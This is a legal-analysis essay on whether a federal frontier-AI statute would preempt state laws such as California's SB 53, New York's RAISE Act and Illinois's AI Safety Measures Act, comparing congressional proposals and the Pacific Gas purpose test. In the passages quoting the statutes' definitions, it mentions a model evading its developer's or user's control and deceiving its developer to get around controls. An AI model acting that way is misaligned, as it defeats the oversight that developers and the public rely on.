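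In an early company challenge to a state AI law, Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague, but did not argue that federal law preempted AB 2013. AB 2013 is not a frontier AI law, but a developer could raise similar objections to a duty to publish safety documents, and none of them depends on what Congress has done.

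The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, has less legal force than the order because its commitments are voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). A developer can keep those promises and also obey state law. If a state demanded more than the Accord does, the developer could not use the Accord as a defense.

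The administration has accepted that it needs Congress, and has proposed a legislative framework under which states could not regulate AI development, on the ground that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the safety of children. The framework would not affect state law until Congress enacted it, and its effect would then depend on the statute's wording.

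### A moratorium that spared some laws by their purpose

A federal statute meant to override state AI laws would probably include an express preemption clause, as the three proposals compared below do. Courts read such clauses differently from the congressional silence that White had to interpret in 1983. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that when Congress has written an express clause, judges should look to its plain wording and not presume that state law survives. Small differences in wording could therefore decide which state laws remain in force.

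The first proposal to advance far in Congress was the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill would have replaced those laws with almost no federal rules.

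The moratorium did mention purpose. It exempted laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy it, or to speed up procedures such as licensing and zoning in ways that would help its adoption. This is almost the reverse of White's test in *Pacific Gas*, which allowed California any purpose except one. Under the moratorium, a law needed a favored purpose and the matching effect. A state could not have saved a frontier AI law by calling it an economic measure, because a duty to publish safety documents does not remove an obstacle to AI.

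A separate exception protected general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill in July 2025.

### The Great American AI Act and "specifically regulating"

Obernolte had supported the moratorium. In June 2026 he and Trahan released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), that combined preemption with federal rules. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and submit to outside audits. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

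This is a target test, under which preemption depends on the activity a state law regulates and not on the state's reason for regulating it. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model or fine-tuning it (training an existing model further for a particular use), and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. The draft would have left in place state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

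Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the three state frontier AI laws. The draft's wording may not have fully done so. These laws regulate some conduct before release, such as how a company assesses a model's risks. But a duty to publish a report when a model comes out applies "upon" deployment, and a duty to report an incident involving a released model applies after it. A state could have argued that the draft's exception saved those duties. Federal lawyers would have replied that the exception was meant for products and services built on models, and the draft does not settle which reading is correct.

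The draft includes a finding that AI development requires "uniform Federal oversight." A court deciding whether Congress had implicitly occupied a wider field would give weight to that phrase. But the next sentence limits the draft's aim to state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and the preemption section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would be odd to infer that Congress had permanently occupied the field when the statute's only express preemption was temporary.

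Bullock supported the draft's federal rules but opposed passing it as written, largely because he thought it would preempt too much. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so no precedent directly controls its meaning. He considers it narrower than "relating to," which can reach any state law with a connection to a subject. He considers it broader than "expressly regulates" in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, which voids a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. He expects courts to ask how a law functions. If companies could realistically obey a law only by changing how they develop a model, he thinks courts would probably find it preempted even if it was framed as a regulation of deployment.

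His main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about pigs that arrive at a slaughterhouse unable to walk. Federal rules let the slaughterhouse hold such a pig for observation and sometimes slaughter it for food. California required the slaughterhouse to kill the animal humanely at once and banned the sale of its meat. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states to add their own requirements on slaughterhouse operations, and California's defenders said the sales ban was not such a requirement because it dealt with what happened to the meat afterward. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses," and that if the ban were valid, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in another way.

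The Court also discussed state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which lower courts had upheld. It said such a ban works "at a remove from the sites and activities" that the federal law most directly governs, because no horses would reach the slaughterhouse. This distinction resembles the one White drew in 1983, when he let California refuse new nuclear plants but not regulate how utilities built or ran them. In the meat case, though, the Court drew the distinction without asking why California had passed its law.

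*National Meat* is good evidence that clever labeling will not protect a state law from preemption. It is weaker evidence about the word "specifically," which the meat statute does not contain, and Bullock concedes that the clauses in the cases he cites are broader than the draft's. *Gade*, a case on hazardous waste workers, may be a better guide because Justice O'Connor's test included "specifically." A court that applied her test would look at function, as Bullock expects, but it would also require more than a side effect on development before finding a state law preempted.

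### The missing word "model"

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in the newsletter Out of Control, accepts that courts might apply a functional test but argues that it would have little effect. Bullock often wrote about laws regulating "AI development," while the draft covers only the development of AI models. A model is the set of numerical values produced by training. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and far more companies build systems than train models. Many state laws call a company that builds such a system a "developer," but under the draft most of its work would count as deployment.

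The two writers disagree about Texas's AI law, which, among other things, forbids developing a system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt the law. His critic answers that the law regulates systems and that the state's attorney general may not seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. The first point is a good one, but the second proves less than the critic suggests, because Texas could wait until a company deployed a system and then penalize the company for how it had developed the model inside.

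The draft is broader than the critic's reply suggests, though the correction matters. Under Section 121's definitions, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version. The section would therefore have covered many smaller companies that adapt a model for their own products, as well as the few that, as the critic points out, spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing each cutting-edge model. The critic also agrees that parts of AB 2013 and one of California's privacy regulations arguably regulate model development, and Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt AB 2013. So the draft would have reached some laws unrelated to catastrophic risk.

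Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is a useful test because both writers discuss it. The act requires "operators," meaning anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public, to make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. Bullock lists it among laws that the draft might or might not preempt, because he thinks training or fine-tuning may be the only realistic way for a company to comply with such laws.

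The Idaho act would survive if a court judged it by its text. It regulates people who offer a service to the public, which happens on or after deployment, and it exempts a model's developer from liability for violations by a separate company that operates the chatbot.

Under a functional test, the court would ask what an operator must do to comply. An operator can display a disclosure without changing the model. It can detect messages about suicide with a separate filter and direct the user to a crisis line, and it can restrict children's accounts. Many operators rent a model from another company and could not retrain it. The act therefore does not function as a command to model developers, and the critic has the better argument about it.

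Bullock's concern would be more serious under a stricter law, such as one that made operators liable whenever a chatbot encouraged self-harm, however hard the user had worked to get around the safeguards. If filters could not meet that standard, an operator might need a model trained differently, and *National Meat* would support preemption. The state would answer that the draft expressly saved laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products. Bullock called that exception somewhat opaque, and a court would have to decide how far it went.

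### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The FRONTIER Act kept the federal rules on transparency and auditing but replaced the preemption clause. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader framework as the June draft. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI welcomed the "narrower preemption," and Bullock and others praised the new bill.

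Under section 9 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of these areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, or of related test results and facts about its models
- audits or other outside checks of that work
- reports to government about safety incidents

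The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of the ways the bill lists, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Whether a state law is void under the clause depends on the law's subject. Like section 274(k) of the Atomic Energy Act, the clause mentions risk, but it does so to describe what a developer must disclose or have audited, not why the state requires it. Suppose a state required AI companies to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and said that it wanted to protect investors. The law would be void because the documents concern catastrophic risk, even though an economic purpose saved California's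 moratorium in 1983.

A state's purpose could still matter in borderline cases. The bill covers disclosures about a model's training only where the disclosure "relates to" assessing, monitoring, communicating or reducing catastrophic risks. If a state required developers to report how much computing power they use for training, the figure could help officials plan the electricity grid, but it could also help people judge how dangerous a model might be. The figure alone does not show which subject the law belongs to, so a court might have to ask why the state wanted it.

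The exceptions leave a similar opening. The bill preserves laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms arising from the use of AI systems. This would protect Idaho's rules for children and largely remove Bullock's concern about such laws. But a state that wanted incident reports from developers could present them as a child protection measure, and a court would then have to decide whether protecting children was really the law's subject. The bill also preserves state rules on deployers and users, provided those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding model development, training, evaluation or release. It preserves general laws that "do not target" AI developers as well. "Target" could mean that the text of a law singles out AI developers, or that legislators had them in mind. The first meaning is easier to apply and fits better with a clause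 that otherwise does not depend on motive.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that poor drafting could extend the clause to safety problems that affect patients and consumers. The text supports this concern, because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and its examples are not limited to catastrophic harm. A state rule requiring developers to report injuries caused by a medical AI model could be preempted, even though an injury to a single patient is not catastrophic. The group also objected that the preemption has no end date and would begin at once, while the federal auditing system would take years to set up.

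The word "new" causes a different problem. The bill's official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but those laws already exist, so a state could argue that their obligations are not "new." The bill's supporters could point out that it forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, and that the ban on enforcement would mean little if it applied only to future statutes. They could also read "new" as meaning additional to the federal rules, but then a state might keep an obligation that copied a federal one. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the word.

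### Room for an implied field

The three subjects in section 9 do not cover everything a state might do about catastrophic risk. A state could require developers to be able to shut a model down, or ban training runs above a certain size. Neither law is obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer challenging either law would have to argue that the FRONTIER Act as a whole occupies the field of catastrophic risk, even though its preemption clause does not say so.

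The exceptions in section 9 would not prevent that argument, because they begin with "Nothing in this section" and so limit only section 9. White read section 274(k) of the Atomic Energy Act the same way, and relied on the rest of that Act to find that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety. A court could find some support for the argument in the rest of the FRONTIER Act. The Act would create a new federal officer for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the outside auditors of the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The official summary says that section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies."

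The better reading is that the field would be no wider than section 9. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings, the Supreme Court reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that matters beyond that point are not preempted. In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the Court described this as only an inference, so a developer could try to rebut it. But the "functions" in the summary are the three that section 9 lists. The bill also makes its emergency powers the exclusive means for any federal officer to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That provision does not mention the states, though Congress could easily have added them.

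The purpose test would matter again only if a court disagreed and found a wider field. Two states might ban the same very large training runs, one because it fears a catastrophe and the other because its power grid cannot supply the electricity. Section 9 probably covers neither ban. But if federal law had also occupied the field of catastrophic risk by implication, a court following *Pacific Gas* could strike down the first ban and uphold the second.

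| Proposal | What triggers preemption | Role of the state's purpose | Room for an implied field |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Regulating AI models or systems | Could save laws that help the spread of AI | Very little, because it set up almost no federal regulation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulating model development | None in the clause | Some, but the preemption would expire after three years |
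| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on three subjects tied to catastrophic risk | None in most cases, but possible at the edges | Some, for laws outside the three subjects |

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that they had published no text, so the bill's wording cannot yet be compared with the FRONTIER Act's. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block a model's release. If a federal agency decided model by model which ones were safe enough, its role would be much more like the NRC's, and the case for implied field preemption would be stronger than under the FRONTIER Act. A clause listing which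 state laws survive would weaken that case.

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

By contrast, Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would keep stronger state rules, making the federal requirements a minimum. A court could hardly find an occupied field in a statute that lets states go further. A developer could still challenge a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law, but the state's reason for passing the rule would not matter.

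## State catastrophic-risk laws under the purpose test

Suppose instead that Congress creates a federal regulator for frontier AI safety, in a statute with no preemption clause and nothing like section 274(k), and a court concludes that Congress has reserved the whole subject to the federal government, as White concluded about nuclear safety. The statute would also have to put duties on AI developers, because the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from a field unless Congress also regulates private companies in it (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025).

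On these assumptions, most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers would be void, because these states have made clear that they want to prevent catastrophes. A few provisions would have a good chance of surviving.

### One definition in three statutes

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment replacing its main text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027.

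All three define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. In California's version, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

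- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it controls models it uses only internally.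 The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ mainly in what they add to these duties.

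| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative findings | Yes | Yes | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Filing needed to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public computing project | Yes, if funded | No | No |
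| Maximum penalty for breaching the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Rules about how a developer builds or runs a model

White first asked whether a state law regulates how a utility builds or runs a plant. If it does, the law is void regardless of the state's purpose. For AI, the equivalent would be a rule on how a developer trains, tests or operates a model.

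The three AI laws regulate companies that build frontier models, and none is a moratorium. California's nuclear law was a moratorium, and an economic purpose could save it because the state was deciding whether to have nuclear plants at all, which it had always been able to do as a regulator of electricity. States have no comparable history of deciding whether anyone may train an AI model.

Even so, a developer could comply with a duty to publish a report or notify the state of an incident without changing how it trains or releases its models. Publishing a weak safety plan may embarrass a company into improving it, but this effect is probably too indirect to count under *English*. The validity of the publication and reporting duties would therefore depend on their purpose.

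The duty to follow the framework is more vulnerable. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help with biological weapons until certain safeguards work. If the company releases the model early, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The state is then enforcing a decision about how safe a model must be before release. A state would probably break White's rule if it made each nuclear utility write its own operating procedures and fined it for departing from them, even though the utility had chosen the procedures.

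California could reply that the developer decides what goes into the framework and may change it without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty is therefore light, but White's rule had no exception for light regulation of a plant's operation.

California could also argue, more persuasively, that the duty only holds companies to their public promises, as a law against deceptive advertising does. But SB 53 separately forbids a large developer to make false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. If honesty were the only aim, the state would have little need for a duty to comply as well. A court would probably strike down the duty to comply at this first step in all three states.

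New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Those words cover building and running a model more directly than anything in SB 53. But in the statement, the developer has to give only its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with no information about the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. A court could reasonably treat this requirement as business registration and then consider its purpose.

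Illinois's audit is harder to classify. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports, and may recommend improvements, but the act does not require the developer to adopt them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, because developers choose and pay them. If that is right, the audit will have little effect on safety decisions, and whether it survives would depend on its purpose.

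### What the states said they were doing

California's legislature stated its purpose clearly in the findings of SB 53, which describe advances in AI "that could pose potential catastrophic risk" that "this act aims to address." It named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, and called incident reports essential for informing the authorities of "risks to public safety." The clause that overrides local ordinances also describes its subject as developers' "management of catastrophic risk."

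In the findings, the legislature also mentions the economic benefits of AI, consumer protection and the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. A lawyer defending the law would quote these passages, but they are mostly about why the legislature did not want to regulate more heavily, and less about what the duties are for.

White accepted California's economic purpose in 1983 largely because a committee report supported it. The equivalent document for SB 53 would hurt the state's case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing two days before the legislature finished passing the bill, describes transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability." The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), refers to protocols that developers use "to mitigate the risk of catastrophic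 harms."

New York copied many of California's findings but left out the sentence about what the act aims to address. It kept the concern about catastrophic risks and the reference to "protection of the public." Its act also lets the regulator require more reporting where this would "facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose" of the law. The regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The act gives that office no task involving banks, insurers or financial markets, though a lawyer might cite its place in the department as a sign of an economic aim.

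Illinois's act has no preamble or findings. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly had findings about catastrophic risk and "collective safety" that closely followed California's. A court that examined the record as the Second Circuit did in *Entergy* might use those findings as evidence of the act's purpose. Judge Karas, who drew no inference from New York's abandoned health bill, probably would not. Neither court would need them to find a safety purpose, because the act has "Safety Measures" in its title and defines the required framework as a way to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks."

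The law's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs."

Governor Pritzker gave the state's lawyers slightly more support. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes him on "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth." The Daily Herald reports that at the signing he also warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people." That warning could be read as an economic purpose, but he did not say which costs he meant, and a governor's remark made after the vote is weak evidence of what the legislature wanted.

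Newsom said little about the law's purpose in his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He defended California's role in shaping AI policy "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." If Congress later created such a framework, a developer would cite this sentence to argue that California had been doing a job that now belonged to the federal government.

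In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said that no US jurisdiction had previously said so clearly that "catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models is worth taking seriously." A court should give his account of the bill's aims less weight than the findings because he did not have a vote.

These statements are probably sincere. Vermont's legislators knew that federal law barred them from regulating nuclear safety and chose their words accordingly, but legislators writing AI bills in 2025 and 2026 had no such reason to avoid the word "safety", because Congress had not occupied the field. All three laws would therefore fail on both the avowed-purpose and actual-motive readings of *Pacific Gas*. Acting before Congress would not help the states, because a federal statute can displace older state laws as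 well as new ones.

### Parts that might survive alone

A court that found a safety purpose would still have to decide whether the whole law was void. All three laws provide for severability, so a court can strike down one provision and leave the others in force. SB 53 also does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." This only restates the Supremacy Clause, but it suggests the legislature would rather keep part of the law than lose all of it. Under *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011), California courts also ask whether the remaining text makes sense and works without the invalid part, and whether the legislature would have passed it alone.

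California's public computing project easily meets these conditions. If the legislature provides the money, a consortium of 14 members would plan CalCompute, a cloud computing cluster for research. The legislature wanted it to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable," but buying computers for researchers does not regulate anyone's model. The enacted Illinois law has no such project to save, although an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, included one called ILCompute.

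**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has violated the act's transparency rules. If a court struck down those rules, the protection for reporting violations would cover little, but the protection for reporting dangers could still apply because it is in the Labor Code and has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

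California would say that this provision protects workers, and could cite *English*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a nuclear worker to sue after she had complained about safety. Under that decision, the provision would probably pass the effect test. Its purpose is harder to defend. The law that Vera English relied on protected everyone from the intentional infliction of emotional distress, while SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. If the aim were to protect workers, it would be odd to exclude an accountant who noticed the same danger. The legislature seems to have cared more about getting the information than about protecting the employee. A court might still uphold the provision because states have long regulated employment, but California should not rely on that outcome.

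Losing this protection would matter more in California than in Illinois. California's general law protects employees who report violations of law, so someone who reported a serious but lawful danger at an AI company could have no protection. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act covers good-faith reports to the government of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, in any industry. That act would survive preemption for the same reason English's claim did.

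**Registration and fees.** New York and Illinois require filings with information that a state might want about any large company. But the fees pay for administering the rest of each act, and a legislature would hardly have created them if the regulator had no other duties to enforce. They would probably be invalidated along with the main duties.

### A framework must exist but need not be good

California would probably point out that SB 53 resembles the moratorium it successfully defended in 1983. The Ninth Circuit had stressed that the state was concerned with whether a waste disposal method existed, not whether it was adequate. Similarly, SB 53 requires large developers to have and publish a safety framework, but no state official decides whether the framework is adequate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any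 particular standards for these disclosures."

Practice so far supports this. Bullock writes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that covers its risk mitigation in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make the company as open as its competitors.

The argument helps at the first step, because it shows that the publication duty does not set a level of safety. It gives much less support for a nonsafety purpose. In 1983 California also had a committee report about costs to explain why it wanted to wait, and there is no such report for SB 53.

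State catastrophic-risk laws also lack the economic link present in Pacific Gas. A method for disposing of nuclear waste would reduce a financial risk for utilities and their customers, but a safety framework saves money only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, which is a safety purpose.

The moratorium also left the judgment about safety to federal officials, while SB 53 leaves it mostly to the developer. SB 53 does let California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's. New York has a similar provision. Illinois would let compliance with federal rules satisfy its whole act if those rules included equivalent audits. These provisions would help the states against a claim of conflict preemption, because a developer could follow one set of rules. They would not save the state laws from field preemption,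 which voids even state rules that agree with federal ones. The states would also still judge whether a federal safety rule was strict enough to replace theirs.

The defence is weakest for Illinois. Its law requires an auditor to write a "detailed assessment" of a developer's internal controls, including how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. That begins to look like a judgment about whether those controls are adequate, even if a private auditor makes it and the company may ignore the advice.

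### A billion dollars of property damage

The states could also point to the definition of catastrophic risk. An incident can qualify without hurting anyone if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Destroying or stealing property is an economic harm, so the states could argue that their laws protect the economy as well as people's lives.

This would satisfy the most lenient reading of *Pacific Gas*, which requires only a plausible nonsafety rationale. It has several problems under the other readings.

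Safety regulation normally protects property too. The Atomic Energy Act authorizes federal standards "to minimize danger to life or property," and nobody concludes that a state may regulate reactors to protect houses from radiation. The FRONTIER Act includes the same $1 billion in property damage in its definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress occupied the field using a definition like that, the field would include property damage.

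Another problem is that the states can prevent the loss only by preventing the dangerous event. The same was true of Utah's rules on the costs of nuclear accidents, which the Tenth Circuit struck down. New York had a better economic argument for its law on the Hudson, because house prices can fall when buyers fear a discharge, even if it is harmless. The losses covered by these AI laws occur only after a model does something dangerous, so a state must judge how dangerous frontier models are to decide how much protection property needs. That judgment is assumed here to be the federal regulator's job.

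The exclusion of share values also suggests that the laws' main purpose is not economic. An AI failure could wipe out billions of dollars in a developer's market value and hurt pension funds across the state, but none of the three laws would count this as property damage. A legislature mainly worried about the economy would have had little reason to exclude such losses.

The states' best example of a purpose other than safety is theft. The definition covers a model that, without human oversight, steals more than $1 billion by deceiving people. That harm is purely financial, and states have always punished fraud, so a separate law on large-scale theft by AI systems could plausibly have a consumer protection purpose. But the three actual laws list theft alongside murder and nuclear weapons, and a developer writes one framework for all of them. Under the reasoning in *Gade*, a law that directly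 and specifically regulates safety does not escape preemption just because it also does something else.

### Disclosure for its own sake

The states could also argue that their purpose is to inform the public. California put "Transparency" in the name of its act, and its legislature said it intended "to create more transparency." The legislature also found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust." Governments make companies disclose many things, such as their finances or the ingredients in food, and people can use the information however they like.

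This argument is convincing for some of the required information. Every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Customers would want this kind of information before choosing a product, and none of it concerns catastrophic risk. All three laws list it in a separate paragraph from the risk assessments, so a court could uphold that paragraph and strike down the next one, which covers the assessments.

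The argument is much weaker for the risk assessments and safety frameworks. California's legislature announced its intent to create transparency, but stated in the same sentence that "collective safety" will depend in part on developers taking due care. It also found that mandatory reporting is needed because companies' voluntary reports do not ensure enough "transparency and protection of the public." These statements, together with the committee's description of transparency as a means to safety, make it hard to present disclosure as the final aim.

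California's legislature also chose which companies to cover based on where it thought the danger was. The risk disclosures apply only to large developers of models above the computing threshold, even though people who use a small company's model have just as much interest in honest information. The legislature explained in its findings that smaller developers might need legislation later if their models came to pose "significant catastrophic risk."

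Some of the information does not reach the public. Large developers send the states confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and all three laws exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. A wish to inform the public cannot explain those reporting duties, which give the state information it needs to respond to danger.

The prohibition on false statements more plausibly has a nonsafety purpose, because preventing deception is a traditional reason to regulate business. But it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it, so a court might still treat it as a safety rule. If it were preempted, the states could still prosecute lies about AI safety under their general fraud laws, which have no safety purpose and apply to every company.

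### SB 1047 and a duty to make models safe

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have been much harder to defend, but Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047 changed several times. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, described the version before the Assembly in June 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to "provide reasonable assurance," under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the developers. According to The New Republic, the bill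 would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

SB 1047 would have failed at the first step because its kill-switch requirement governed how a developer designs and runs a model, much as a rule on the thickness of containment walls governs how a utility builds a reactor. A company that could not give the required assurance would have had to change the model or give it up. The bill's purpose would therefore not have mattered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2024 that the bill aimed to "mitigate the risk of catastrophic harms," but the bill would have failed even if its stated aim had been to keep insurance affordable.

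The argument about existence and adequacy would not be available either. A state agency overseeing sworn assurances would have to judge how much assurance was reasonable, and its judgment could differ from the federal regulator's. Proposition 15 would have created a similar arrangement for nuclear plants in 1976 by having California's legislature decide whether reactor safety systems were good enough.

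SB 1047's liability provisions might have done better under the purpose test than the rest of the bill. Ball and Rozenshtein objected that the bill would make developers liable for what users did with their models. In *Silkwood*, the Supreme Court allowed state damages for a nuclear injury because Congress had assumed that such remedies would remain available. A state law that let victims of an AI disaster sue for compensation might survive on the same ground, but only if there were similar evidence of what Congress assumed when it passed the federal AI statute.

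New York also dropped a substantive safety duty. Before the RAISE Act became law, Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that the bill would bar the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. The state would have had to judge each model's safety to enforce that rule. The amended act has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

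A developer challenging SB 53 might cite SB 1047 as evidence of California's real purpose. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the 2025 committee analysis of SB 53 begins with the earlier one. White refused to count Proposition 15 against the 1976 moratorium, but the committee behind the moratorium had distinguished its bills from the initiative, saying that its bills did not address the safety of waste disposal. The committee that analyzed SB 53 called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and presented it as a lighter way of making AI developers safe and accountable. A court would therefore have better reason to connect the two AI bills than White had to connect the two nuclear measures, though SB 53's own findings show its purpose clearly enough that the comparison is unnecessary.

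## A line drawn by motive compared with lines drawn by effect, target or subject

If Congress put a federal agency in charge of frontier AI safety, it would have to decide what the states could still do. *Pacific Gas*, the later nuclear cases and the bills in Congress suggest four ways to draw the line:

- Avowed purpose: a state law is void if the state says it wants to prevent AI catastrophes.
- Effect: a state law is void if it directly and substantially affects developers' decisions about how safe a model must be, whatever the state's reason.
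- Target: a state law is void if it regulates how companies train, test or release AI models.
- Subject list: Congress names the topics that are closed to the states, as the FRONTIER Act does with disclosure, audits and incident reports.

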